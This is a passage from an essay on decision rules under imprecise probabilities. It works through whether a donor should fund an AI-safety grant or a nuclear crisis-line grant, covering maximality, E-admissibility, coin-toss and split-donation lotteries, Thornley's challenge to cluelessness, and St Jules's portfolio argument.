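So grant A ranks above grant N only if its expected value is higher on every function. If it were ahead on 999 functions and tied on the thousandth, it would not rank above grant N. Nor would the grants be exactly equal, since for that Mogensen requires their expected values to match on every function. The test may go back to work by the economist Amartya Sen in 1970, according to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*

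The donor can subtract grant N's value from grant A's on each function. If the lowest difference is positive, grant A ranks higher. Troffaes interprets this as a willingness to pay something to have the first option instead of the second. Both values must come from the same function, which is easy to forget when the donor has written down only a range for each grant.

### Chance, fraction and stake

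In a simple model, each grant is worth *p* × *r* × *V*, where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe this century if the donor does nothing, *r* is the fraction of that chance that the grant removes, and *V* is the value humanity loses if the catastrophe happens. If *p* is 1% and *r* is one in 100,000, the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million, so it is worth a ten-millionth of *V*.

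We can start by giving both catastrophes the same *V*, since each would by definition destroy humanity's long-term potential. A crisis line might also save a great many lives by preventing a nuclear war that humanity would have survived. We treat that benefit as a side effect of grant N, and the model leaves out side effects for now.

The numbers are easier to read in units of one hundred-millionth of *V*. A grant that removes one part per million of a 1% risk is worth one unit, so a grant's value in these units is the risk in percent multiplied by the parts per million it removes.

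A donor needs a range for *r* only when the evidence doesn't settle the odds of a project's possible results. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of removing 50 parts per million of the risk. This is ordinary uncertainty within one probability function, and *r* is the average, 5 parts per million.

The two illustrative cases in the table use the donor's ranges of 1% to 20% for AI catastrophe and 0.05% to 0.5% for nuclear catastrophe.

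| | AI risk removed by A (per million) | Nuclear risk removed by N (per million) | Value of A (units) | Value of N (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 to 200 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Case 2 | 1 to 10 | 5 to 20 | 1 to 200 | 0.25 to 10 |

In case 1, each grant removes one part in 100,000 of the risk it targets. Grant A is worth between 10 and 200 units and grant N at most 5, so grant A ranks higher. Grant A's range is far wider than grant N's, but this does not count against it. The donor is very unsure how much better grant A is but certain that it is better.

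Case 2 allows that the nuclear grant may remove a larger share of its risk than the AI grant does. If the donor admits every combination of the four inputs, one function in the set puts AI catastrophe at 1% and nuclear catastrophe at 0.5%, with grant A removing 1 part per million of the AI risk and grant N removing 20 parts per million of the nuclear risk. Grant A is then worth 1 unit and grant N is worth 10. Another function puts the risks at 20% and 0.05%, with the grants removing 10 and 5 parts per million, so grant A is worth 200 units and grant N is worth 0.25. Each grant is worth more than the other on at least one function, so they are incomparable.

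Grant A's range in case 2 is higher than grant N's at both ends, 1 against 0.25 and 200 against 10, but that isn't enough to rank it first. Grant A is worth 1 unit on a probability function where AI risk is low, and grant N is worth 0.25 units on one where nuclear risk is low. These can be different functions, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which grant is better on either.

### The ratio that decides the matter

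Grant A is worth more than grant N on a given function when

*p*(A) × *r*(A) × *V* > *p*(N) × *r*(N) × *V*.

The common *V* cancels, and rearranging the rest gives

*p*(A) / *p*(N) > *r*(N) / *r*(A).

The left side is how many times more probable AI catastrophe is than nuclear catastrophe. The right side is how many times larger a fraction of its own risk grant N removes than grant A does. If that fraction is three times as large for grant N, AI catastrophe has to be more than three times as probable as nuclear catastrophe for grant A to be better.

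When the donor admits all combinations, grant A wins on every function only if the lowest ratio of the two probabilities exceeds the highest ratio of the fractions. The lowest ratio of the probabilities is 1% to 0.5%, or 2. Grant A therefore passes the test in case 1, where the ratio of the fractions is always 1, but fails it in case 2, where that ratio can reach 20. Grant N doesn't win on every function in case 2 either, because the highest ratio of the probabilities, 400, is not below the lowest ratio of the fractions, 0.5.

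If a nuclear catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as an AI catastrophe, the right side becomes *k* × *r*(N) / *r*(A). In case 1, if a donor could not rule out that a nuclear catastrophe is twice as bad, both sides would equal 2 at the extreme probability function. The grants would tie on that function, so grant A would no longer rank above grant N.

The small-improvement test confirms that the grants in case 2 are not equal. If grant N becomes 10% more effective, its value runs from 0.275 to 11 units. It still loses on the function where grant A is worth 200 and wins on the one where grant A is worth 1. The result is the same if grant A becomes 10% more effective instead. To win on every function, grant A would have to become more than ten times as valuable, and grant N more than 800 times as valuable. Grant A is much closer to winning on every function, but this does not change the test's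 result.

The result in Case 1 is fragile. To check how much it depends on the vague ends of the two probability ranges, we can move them outward by a factor of two, which puts AI catastrophe at 0.5% to 40% and nuclear catastrophe at 0.025% to 1%. The lowest ratio of AI to nuclear probability then falls from 2 to 0.5. Grant A is worth 5 to 400 units and grant N is worth 0.25 to 10, and the grants become incomparable. Extending only the AI range, down to the superforecasters' 0.38%, would also make them incomparable, since grant A could then be worth only 3.8 units against grant N's 5.

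However, the superforecasters' figure for AI was about five times their figure for nuclear war. The ratio was also five in the 2008 conference survey, and it is a hundred in Ord's figures. The ratio of 2 comes from pairing one person's low figure for AI with another's high figure for nuclear war. (Pamlin and Armstrong give no lowest ratio, because their range for AI starts at zero.) Three sources are too few to fix a limit, but since the ratio decides the comparison, the donor should judge it directly instead of deriving it from two separate ranges. With a lowest ratio of 5, grant A would easily win case 1.

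### Overlapping ranges and shared inputs

Grant A wins in case 1, where the ranges don't overlap, and the grants are incomparable in case 2, where they do. But overlap isn't what makes options incomparable.

Suppose that grant A is worth 3*V* and grant N is worth 2*V*, and that the donor's only view about *V* is that it lies between 1 and 1,000. Grant A is then worth between 3 and 3,000, and grant N between 2 and 2,000. Although these ranges overlap almost completely, grant A is worth more on every function, because *V* is the same for both grants on any one function. The difference between them is *V*, which is at least 1.

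A donor who compared only the two ranges would be using a weaker rule called interval dominance. Under this rule, grant A beats grant N only if A's lowest value is higher than N's highest. Here A's lowest value is 3 and N's highest is 2,000, so A does not beat N. In Troffaes's coin example, the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The heads bet pays 4 units on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth between 1.12 and 2.8 units. Another bet pays 4.1 units on heads but loses 0.3 on tails, so it is worth between about 0.93 and 2.78. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance does not rank the bets. Yet the first bet is worth more at every admissible chance of heads, with a lead that shrinks from 0.188 units at 28% to 0.02 units at 70%.

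Interval dominance is useful when there are many options, because it needs only the lowest and highest value of each. With *n* options it takes 2*n* calculations, while maximality takes *n*² − *n*. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance first to quickly eliminate hopeless options. With only two grants it saves no work, since it takes four calculations and maximality takes two.

Both of the donor's grants depend on the value of the future and on whether anyone in power takes notice of the work they fund. Suppose grant A removes 3 parts per million of its risk and grant N removes 4, each multiplied by an "influence factor" that could be anything from 1 to 5. Written as separate ranges, the fractions are 3 to 15 and 4 to 20 parts per million. The ratio of N's fraction to A's then seems to go as high as 20 to 3, or about 6.7, which is too high for grant A to win. But if the factor is the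 same for both grants, it cancels, and the ratio is four thirds on every function, which is below 2, so grant A wins.

That comparison depends entirely on the assumption that influence is the same for both grants, which may be false. AI companies might act on test results quickly while nuclear-armed governments ignore a proposal for years. A donor who thinks this is possible needs a separate influence factor for each grant, which may make the grants incomparable again.

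### What published comparisons suggest about the fraction removed

Most published comparisons of AI and nuclear work don't report *r*, but a few include enough information to calculate it. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety research with preparations for feeding people after a nuclear war. Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms or seaweed. Both halves of the paper's model use the same limit on the value of the future and express gains as a percentage of it, so *V* cancels in the comparison.

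For AI, they assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would prevent a further 3% of the bad outcomes. So each added researcher would prevent 0.006% on average. They multiplied this by 1.4 because the first researchers added achieve more than later ones, and by 2.3 because a new researcher may draw in others. A career's work costs $6 million. These figures are the means of wide distributions, and a rough calculation with them gives an *r* of about 320 parts per million for $10 million.

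In a survey, researchers on global catastrophic risks estimated on average that spending about $100 million on resilient foods would remove 30% of the long-run damage from a full-scale nuclear war. If the effect is proportional to spending, about $10 million would remove 3%, or 30,000 parts per million.

Both figures are far higher than those in case 2, but only their ratio matters for the ranking, and it is about 93. The ratio of the donor's two probabilities ranges from 2 to 400, so the AI work ranks higher on some probability functions and the food work on others. If the plans go out of date after twenty years (the average in the survey-based model) and nuclear risk is spread evenly over the century, the ratio of the two figures drops to about 25. This is still between 2 and 400, so neither grant ranks higher on every function.

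Denkenberger and colleagues reached a firmer conclusion. In their survey-based model, they were 84% confident that even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than a dollar for AI safety. In a second model, with inputs chosen by Sandberg, they were 93% confident. Their conclusion was firmer partly because they expected nuclear war to do much more damage to the long-run future than the donor expects. Multiplying the mean annual chance of war by the mean loss gives an expected loss of about 0.25% of the future's value per year in the first model and 0.035% in the second. The donor's highest figure, 0.5% by 2100, comes to about 0.007% per year.

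There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Two of the eight co-wrote the paper, and four were affiliated with the organization that ran the survey, which works on resilient foods. The paper discusses these biases. Its AI inputs also date from 2022 or earlier. Grant N is also for crisis lines, not food. According to the paper, the world already spends billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, so another $10 million for prevention could remove a much smaller fraction of the risk than the first $10 million for a neglected kind of preparation.

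Their check on the result shows how much the decision rule matters. To reverse the conclusion, they had to move the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at the same time. That is reassuring for someone with a single probability distribution, because so many pessimistic values are unlikely to be right at once. But a representor that admits all combinations includes a probability function with all those pessimistic inputs, and that one function is enough to stop resilient foods from ranking above AI safety. This could be a flaw in the rule or in the decision to admit all combinations, and the donor can at least change that decision.

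Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, has published more recent figures. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* uses data from March 2026 to score several charitable funds. For a donor who values future generations and is neutral about risk, a nuclear fund scores 1.11 × 10³¹ and an AI fund 1.10 × 10³⁰, so the nuclear score is about ten times as high. Anyone who accepted both that lead and the running example's probabilities would have to believe that the fraction of nuclear risk removed by nuclear money is between 20 and 4,000 times the fraction of AI risk removed by AI money. In Case 2, that ratio is at most 20.

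If the model gives little or no weight to the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes, both scores become negative, meaning that either fund would do harm on balance. The AI fund's score is then about fifty times as bad as the nuclear fund's. The ratio condition stops working if an *r* can be negative, because a grant might increase the risk it targets. The donor then has to go back to subtracting one grant's value from the other's on each function.

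Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that the division of extinction risk among AI, nuclear war and biological threats is uncertain, and that small changes to it can move large parts of a recommended budget. The fraction of each risk that a grant removes is also uncertain. Rethink Priorities scores Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund and has received grants from Longview, but says it does its analyses independently. Impact List, a site that ranks donors by the expected value of their gifts, reaches the opposite ranking. Its default assumptions make AI existential risk the most cost-effective cause, according to *Introducing Impact List*.

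Some people try to avoid estimating *r* by dividing each risk by the money already going toward it. The forecaster who put extinction from nuclear war at 6 in a trillion per year calculates that AI carries 59.8 million times as much near-term extinction risk per dollar of current spending. But in the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, the same person guesses that the best AI grants are much less than 59.8 million times as cost-effective as the best nuclear ones. A neglected risk may be cheap to reduce, or it may be neglected because nobody knows how to reduce it.

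None of this determines *r* for either grant. The published ratios favor nuclear work by factors of about twenty to several thousand, while a default ranking favors AI, and most of the ratios are for projects other than the donor's. If anything, case 2 is too narrow. A donor who relied on case 1 would be assuming away the hardest part of the comparison.

### Finding the input that matters

When two grants are incomparable, the donor can find out which input is responsible and how much better the evidence would have to be to make them comparable. Case 2 is an example.

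The function that is worst for grant A sets the risks at 1% and 0.5% and the fractions at 1 and 20 parts per million. Under this function, grant A is worth 1 unit and grant N is worth 10.

Next, the donor should ask whether that function belongs in the representor at all. It combines four extreme values that may not go together. Perhaps a risk is high because the problem is hard, and $10 million achieves less on a hard problem. Suppose that grant A would remove 10 parts per million of an AI risk of 1% but only 1 part per million of a risk of 20%, while grant N would remove 20 parts per million of a nuclear risk of 0.05% but only 5 of a risk of 0.5%. Grant A is then worth 10 units at the low AI risk and 20 at the high one, and grant N is worth 1 unit at the low nuclear risk and 2.5 at the high one. Grant A wins in all four combinations, though all four ranges are as wide as before. But a donor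 might equally think that a risk is high because few people are working on it, so that money achieves more where the risk is higher. For AI, the low risk then goes with the small reduction and the high risk with the large one, and grant A is again worth anything from 1 to 200 units.

If the function is kept, the third step is to change one input at a time while leaving the other three at their worst values for grant A.

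| Input | Range in case 2 | What grant A needs | Possible within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 1% to 20% | Above 10% | Yes |
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe | 0.05% to 0.5% | Below 0.05% | No |
| AI risk removed by A | 1 to 10 per million | Above 10 per million | No |
| Nuclear risk removed by N | 5 to 20 per million | Below 2 per million | No |

The chance of AI catastrophe is the only input that could settle the comparison by itself, and the lower end of its range would have to rise from 1% to more than 10%. That would mean rejecting both Carlsmith's original 5% and the AI researchers' median of 5%, which would take very strong new evidence. For grant N to win, the donor would have to close an 800-fold gap. No single input could close it, because the widest of the four ranges spans only a factor of 20.

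However, smaller changes to several inputs can together close a tenfold gap, because their effects multiply. For example, the donor could raise the lowest chance of AI catastrophe to 2%, raise the least that grant A might remove to 3 parts per million, and lower the most that grant N might remove to 10 parts per million. These changes, by factors of 2, 3 and 2, multiply to 12. Grant A would then be worth at least 6 units and grant N at most 5.

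The two fractions are probably the better place to look for that evidence. No one can observe a century's risk of catastrophe, but the donor can check whether earlier tests of AI models led a company to delay or change a release, or whether governments used the last crisis line that someone paid to improve. The answers won't give an exact *r*, but they might show that the most pessimistic figure for one grant, or the most hopeful figure for the other, is unsupported. The donor should then repeat the comparison after widening the new ranges by a factor of two at each end, because that would eliminate a lead of 6 units to 5.

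## Comparing three or more options and splitting the money

When grant A and grant N are the only options, maximality and E-admissibility rule out the same choices. They can differ when there is a third option, and donors nearly always have one because they can usually divide the money.

### How the two rules come apart

Let EV(X, *p*) be the expected value of option X on the probability function *p*. The two rules are then:

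- **Maximality** permits X if, for every available option Y, some function *p* in the representor gives EV(X, *p*) ≥ EV(Y, *p*).
- **E-admissibility** permits X if some function *p* in the representor gives EV(X, *p*) ≥ EV(Y, *p*) for every available option Y.

Maximality and E-admissibility differ mainly in the order of "every" and "some", as Bradley (2015) notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. Maximality allows X to match each rival on a different function, while E-admissibility requires X to match all of them on the same one.

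Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits, and it can permit others too. If X comes first or ties for first on one probability function, no rival beats it on that function, so no rival can beat it on all of them.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that outsiders can influence either AI companies or nuclear-armed governments but not both, and the donor doesn't know which. Let *q* be the credence that it is the companies. Grant A is worth 10 units if it is the companies and nothing if it isn't, so its expected value is 10*q*. Grant N is worth 10(1 − *q*). The evidence is so thin that *q* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A third grant would stockpile food against a global famine, and it is worth 4 units on every function. (These units have nothing to do with those in cases 1 and 2.)

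| *q* | Grant A | Grant N | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The values of grants A and N always add up to 10, so the better of the two is worth at least 5. The stockpile is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility rules it out. But the stockpile is worth more than grant A when *q* is below 0.4, and more than grant N when *q* is above 0.6, so neither grant dominates it and maximality permits it.

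If the stockpile were worth 6 units, it would be the best option whenever *q* was between 0.4 and 0.6, and both rules would permit it. They disagree when it is worth at least 1 unit but less than 5. At the bottom of that range maximality looks very lax, since it would let the donor buy a stockpile worth 1 unit when one of the other grants is always worth at least 5. (Γ-maximin, a rule that looks only at each option's worst expected value, would go further and require the stockpile at 4, because A and N could each be worth as little as 1.)

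### Tossing a coin, or splitting the money

The donor could also toss a fair coin and fund grant A on heads and grant N on tails. This is a mixed action, a plan to choose among options by a lottery with known chances. Its expected value is

½ × 10*q* + ½ × 10(1 − *q*) = 5.

The *q* cancels out, so the toss is worth 5 units on every function and dominates the stockpile, which is worth 4. The donor has learned nothing about who will listen, but the coin's known chances give the plan a precise value. Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1961 about bets on an urn of unknown composition. A gambler who tosses a coin to decide which of two colors to bet on has an exactly even chance of being right, whatever is in the urn.

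The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it picks grant A with chance *s*, the plan is worth 9 − 8*s* units when *q* is 0.1 and 1 + 8*s* units when *q* is 0.9. Both values are above 4 when *s* is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

Troffaes's coin example includes a similar case, a bet that pays 2.35 units whichever way the coin lands. Maximality permits this bet, although on every probability function some other bet is better. A gambler who instead takes the tails bet with a 20% chance and the cautious bet with an 80% chance expects 2.4 units whether the coin lands heads or tails. Troffaes suggests that the sure 2.35 should perhaps not count as optimal. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option on every function in this way. The option is best on at least one function, and there the lottery's value is an average of values no higher than the option's.

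For most donors, splitting the money is more natural than tossing a coin. If returns are proportional to spending, giving $5 million to each grant is worth 5*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is again 5 units on every function. The split is worth more if the first $5 million in each field achieves more than the second. For example, if half a grant achieves 60% of what a whole one would, the split is worth 6 units. But if $5 million is too little to build a crisis line, half the money may be wasted, and the split may be worth less than the stockpile.

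Neither method helps the donor choose between A and N. With proportional returns, the value of a split is an average of the values of the two grants, so a split is never better than the better grant. When the grants are incomparable, as in case 2 of the earlier comparison, a split is incomparable with both, but the donor can still use it to eliminate third options.

### The theorem and its conditions

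The coin toss is an instance of a general theorem. If no function in the representor makes an option best or tied for best, then some lottery over the other options dominates it. The theorem comes from game theory, where the options are strategies and the probability functions are beliefs about what the opponents will do. It is known as Pearce's lemma, after Pearce (1984), *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, states that some lottery strictly dominates a strategy if and only if no belief makes that strategy a best response.

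Pearce's proof uses a zero-sum game, and a version with the three grants shows why the result holds. The donor chooses a lottery over A and N, and an opponent chooses *q* to make the lottery's lead over the stockpile as small as possible. If the opponent goes first, the donor can always respond with a grant that beats the stockpile, because the stockpile is never best. The opponent's best choice is *q* = 0.5, which leaves the donor a lead of 1 unit. In games of this kind, a player who can use lotteries does just as well by going first. So some lottery must lead by at least 1 unit whatever *q* the opponent chooses, and that lottery is a fair coin flip between A and N.

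So when lotteries are available, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options, as Troffaes points out. This result holds only under certain conditions, one of which matters to a donor.

The representor has to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the donor has two advisers, who put *q* at 0.1 and 0.9, and refuses to consider anything in between. A stockpile worth 6 units is then never best, because on each function one of the grants is worth 9. Yet no lottery over A and N dominates the stockpile, because the lottery's values on the two functions average 5, so at least one of them is 5 or less. E-admissibility still forbids the stockpile, but there is no longer a better lottery to offer a donor who objects.

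A donor could reasonably refuse to average, since averaging can create correlations that neither adviser believes in. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that convexity is controversial and consider only cases where they think it is not.

Their own version of the theorem applies directly to sets of probabilities. It requires the convex set either to be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, or to be open, with a finite number of options. It also shows that the lottery needs to include only options that are each best on some function. Zimper extends Pearce's lemma from finite sets of strategies to compact ones, such as all the amounts a donor could give from $0 to $10 million, inclusive.

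### The case against comparing options in pairs

Schervish and colleagues prefer E-admissibility to maximality, which compares options two at a time. They show that pairwise comparisons can miss something even when every lottery is available.

Their example has three states of the world and three options. The first option pays 0.2 in every state. The second pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the others. The third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. They choose the set of probabilities so that the third option could tie for best at only one point, on the boundary of the set, where the states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

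If the set includes the point, both rules permit the third option. If the set leaves out the point and part of the boundary next to it, the third option is never best, so E-admissibility forbids it. But no lottery over the first two options beats the third on every remaining probability function, so maximality permits the third option in both cases and doesn't distinguish between the two states of belief.

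This is mathematically decisive, but it should not influence a donor much, because someone who can't say whether the range for AI catastrophe ends at 20% or 25% does not know whether it includes a particular point on its boundary.

A simpler argument is stronger. In the committee analogy, every member would fund something other than the stockpile. Even Mogensen, who defends maximality, lists first among its faults that it can permit an act that would be impermissible however the person's credences were made precise.

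### The case for maximality

Mogensen's first argument for maximality concerns ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people show this preference by choosing bets I and IV at Ellsberg's urn. No single probability function supports both choices, so Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility rules out this pair of preferences while maximality allows it.

That conclusion does not seem to follow. Each decision at the urn is between two bets, so both rules permit bet I and then bet IV. E-admissibility would forbid this pair of choices only if the gambler had to use the same probability function both times, which Levi denies.

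Maximality and E-admissibility treat ambiguity aversion differently when there are three bets. Suppose one bet pays $100 on black, another pays $100 on yellow, and a third pays $90 on red. The red bet is worth $30 on every probability function, while the better of the other two is always worth at least $33.33. A gambler who takes red gives up money to get known odds, which maximality permits but E-admissibility does not. The gambler could instead get known odds by tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow, which is worth $33.33 on every function, so it is hard to see why anyone should take red.

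The second argument is that E-admissibility makes a choice depend too much on which other options are available. E-admissibility would permit the stockpile at 4 if grant A were the only alternative, or if grant N were, but it forbids the stockpile when both grants are available. Bradley objects that someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should still be willing to choose steak when all three are on the menu. Mogensen similarly requires that a preference between two options stay the same when more options are added.

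A decent reply is that when grant A is the only rival, the stockpile is a safeguard in case AI companies won't listen. Grant N is a safeguard against the same thing, and it is worth far more than the stockpile on the functions where that safeguard matters most. Adding N therefore gives the donor a new reason not to buy the stockpile, whereas a diner gets no new reason to avoid steak when chicken is added to the menu.

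Under maximality, too, whether an option is permissible depends on which other options are available, as both Bradley and Mogensen accept. Suppose another charity offers to do the work of grant A slightly better, for a value of 10*q* + 0.5. Grant A is now impermissible, while grant N, which was incomparable with grant A, remains permissible. Bradley doesn't count this as a flaw, because options can be good in different ways and a new option may be better than only one of them.

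Bradley also asks why a lottery should count against an option when the chooser has no lotteries to choose from. That is a fair question in such cases, but a donor can almost always toss a coin or split the money.

Bradley concludes that maximality is good for rejecting options but not for endorsing the ones it leaves. In Bradley's example, a coin may be biased to any degree. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny bonus whatever happens. With a bonus of one penny, the first bet is better unless the chance of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%. Maximality and E-admissibility both still permit the second bet, because it is best at those extremes.

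*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) introduces a compromise rule, with an adjustable limit on how far a maximal option may fall short of E-admissibility. It also measures how large a set of probability functions an E-admissible option is best on. With the stockpile at 6 units, that set runs from *q* = 0.4 to *q* = 0.6, a quarter of the whole range. At 5.1 units, it runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, and a donor could reasonably be wary of an option that is best on so narrow a range. But the width of the set is not a probability, and treating it as one would bring back the precise credences that the donor had no grounds for.

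A donor with a convex representor doesn't have to settle the dispute between maximality and E-admissibility. If the donor includes the possible splits and lotteries among the options, maximality forbids everything that E-admissibility forbids. When the representor isn't convex, maximality is the safer rule, because E-admissibility can reject an option that no available plan dominates.

### Thornley's challenge

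In August 2026 mixed actions became part of the argument about cluelessness. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, ran an essay competition as part of its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The competition was for critiques of the argument that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one act to another, because people are unaware of too many of the possible outcomes. Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* won first prize.

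Thornley imagines a claim so obscure that a person's credence in it ranges from below 1% to above 99%. The person can choose an option that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, one that saves 100 lives if it is false, or one that saves 1 life for certain. Neither of the first two options dominates the third, because each saves less than 1 life in expectation on some probability functions. But on every function at least one of them saves 50 lives or more in expectation, so the third option is never the best. Thornley thinks it is plainly wrong to choose it.

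For anyone who does not share that intuition, Thornley adds a coin toss between the two large gambles. The toss saves 50 lives in expectation on every probability function, so it dominates saving one life for certain. By the unawareness argument's own standards, preferring the toss is then justified. The theorem extends this result to every option that is never best, so if such options exist, some preferences are justified.

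From this Thornley derives a rule that forbids any option that isn't best on any function and permits any option that is uniquely best on at least one. No alternative, including a lottery, can dominate an option that is uniquely best on some function. Thornley suggests finding such an option by maximizing expected value on the probabilities a person would give if forced to name numbers. With the three grants, the rule permits A and N and forbids the stockpile at 4. It does not cover options that are only ever tied for best, such as the even split, which ties with both grants at *q* = 0.5 and is behind one of them at every other value of *q*.

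Jesse Clifton, one of the three judges, liked the argument but raised three objections. One is that being best on a single function gives an act very little support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, where the best act is leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton would not let such support outweigh other moral views, and thinks an act that common-sense morality strongly favors should stay permissible even if its consequences are never best. Thornley agrees that such an act could be permissible all things considered, so they disagree less here than it first appears.

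Clifton also doubts that people can tell which of their options are best on at least one function, because real choices vary in so many ways that almost any plan may have a slightly better variant. Thornley answers that a finite list always has at least one best option on each function, and that extreme options, such as giving away all one's money, are the easiest to identify.

The last objection is that a donor shouldn't prefer the coin toss to the stockpile when neither result of the toss is preferable to the stockpile. The donor knows that the preference will disappear once the coin lands. If it lands on heads, the choice is between grant A and the stockpile, which are incomparable. Thornley replies that rejecting the preference means giving up at least one of three principles, including that an option with the higher expected value on every function is better. A commenter on the essay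 gave another reason to accept such preferences. Someone who can help either Amy or Bobby may have no preference between them and still prefer to toss a coin, because that is fairer.

Clifton suggests avoiding this problem by adding functions to the representor on which the coin and the uncertain claim are correlated. For example, *q* could be 0.5 overall but 0.1 if the coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails. On this function, the coin tends to select the useless grant and the toss is worth 1 unit, so the toss no longer dominates the stockpile. Thornley objects that no amount of reflection would lead anyone to believe that a fair coin was linked to the behavior of AI companies or governments. Clifton concedes that such functions would describe how a person chooses rather than what they believe.

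An even split of the money avoids both problems. It is still worth 5 units on Clifton's added functions, because it doesn't involve a coin. And if the donor makes both payments at once, she has no later chance to reconsider. A donor who pays for grant A first and waits a year before paying for grant N will face the same difficulty as the gambler whose coin has landed.

In the essay, Thornley proposed a test of "flanking variants" to show that real options can fail the rule. The test compares an option with its nearest neighbors. Thornley argued that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is never best if reflection on present evidence could never show that it is better than giving $4.99 and also better than giving $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the $5 gift might tie with its neighbors, and that an option tied for best still counts as best. Thornley accepted this and wrote that the test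 "doesn't actually work to rule out actions".

The test can wrongly reject an even split between A and N. With proportional returns, the even split is never better than both a 49–51 split and a 51–49 split, so it fails the test. But all three splits tie for best at *q* = 0.5, and no lottery dominates any of them. Thornley falls back on asking whether reflection could lead someone to judge an option best, alone or tied, among everything available. He still thinks that the $5 gift fails, but admits that this test is much harder to run. Without an easier test, the essay proves that some preferences would be justified if some options are never best, but leaves it uncertain which real donations are never best. The judges reported that the competition had not significantly changed their minds.

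### Portfolios that beat doing nothing

A donor may also worry that each grant could do more harm than good. Michael St Jules has argued that a combination of projects can be better than inaction on every worldview the donor finds plausible, even when each project alone might be harmful. A worldview here includes moral beliefs, such as how much animals matter, as well as beliefs about the facts. St Jules's invented example has three programs, with effects per unit of money on three groups:

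| | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty program | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed-animal program | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Wild-animal program | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 unit, 4 units and 5 units | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each program alone might harm at least one group. The last row combines them, giving 1 unit of money to the first program, 4 to the second and 5 to the third. This combination benefits all three groups even in the worst case. St Jules concludes that doing nothing is impermissible for anyone who can afford the combination. St Jules would also choose only among portfolios that beat inaction on every worldview, but presents this as a personal preference, because impartiality gives no obvious reason to use inaction as the benchmark.

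A commenter pointed out that the donor doesn't need a portfolio if the effects on the three groups can be added up on one scale. The worst cases for the three programs are then −250, −10 and 80, so the wild-animal program, at 80, is better than inaction by itself. More generally, when the ranges are independent, a portfolio's worst case is a weighted sum of its members' worst cases, so it can be positive only if at least one of theirs is.

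In two situations, hedging can therefore do something that no single project can. The first is when the donor has no common scale for the different effects, as may happen with effects on humans and animals. The second is when the projects' values are linked, so that one does well where the other does badly.

Grants A and N are linked in this way through *q*. Suppose each also does 3 units of harm whatever happens. Grant A is then worth 10*q* − 3, which rises from −2 to 6 as *q* increases, while grant N's value falls from 6 to −2. Either grant could be worse than doing nothing, but an even split is worth 2 units on every probability function. If the two values varied independently between −2 and 6, some function would put both at −2, and the split would also be worth −2.

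Inaction has the same role here as the stockpile in the earlier example. Under the theorem's conditions, some mixture of the grants beats inaction on every function in the donor's representor if and only if inaction is not best on any of them. If both grants do more harm than good on even one function, no mixture beats inaction on every function. Whether the representor contains such a function depends largely on the grants' side effects.

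## Adding the long-run effects of each grant

The comparison of grants A and N has so far left out most of their side effects, many of which will occur long after the donor's death. A donor who includes them may no longer be able to rank the two grants.

### How small acts change the distant future

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of what our acts bring about. The argument starts from acts that change who is born. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help slightly changes when both people reach each later point of their journeys, so they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is almost certain to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different person is then born, lives a whole life and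 has different descendants.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarize Lenman's argument. Acts that affect who exists normally have vast and untraceable consequences. Many of the most important acts affect who exists directly, and many trivial ones do so eventually. We can therefore foresee only a tiny fraction of the consequences. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, but Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

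Mogensen retells a story about Johann Kühberger, later the music director of Passau's cathedral, who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

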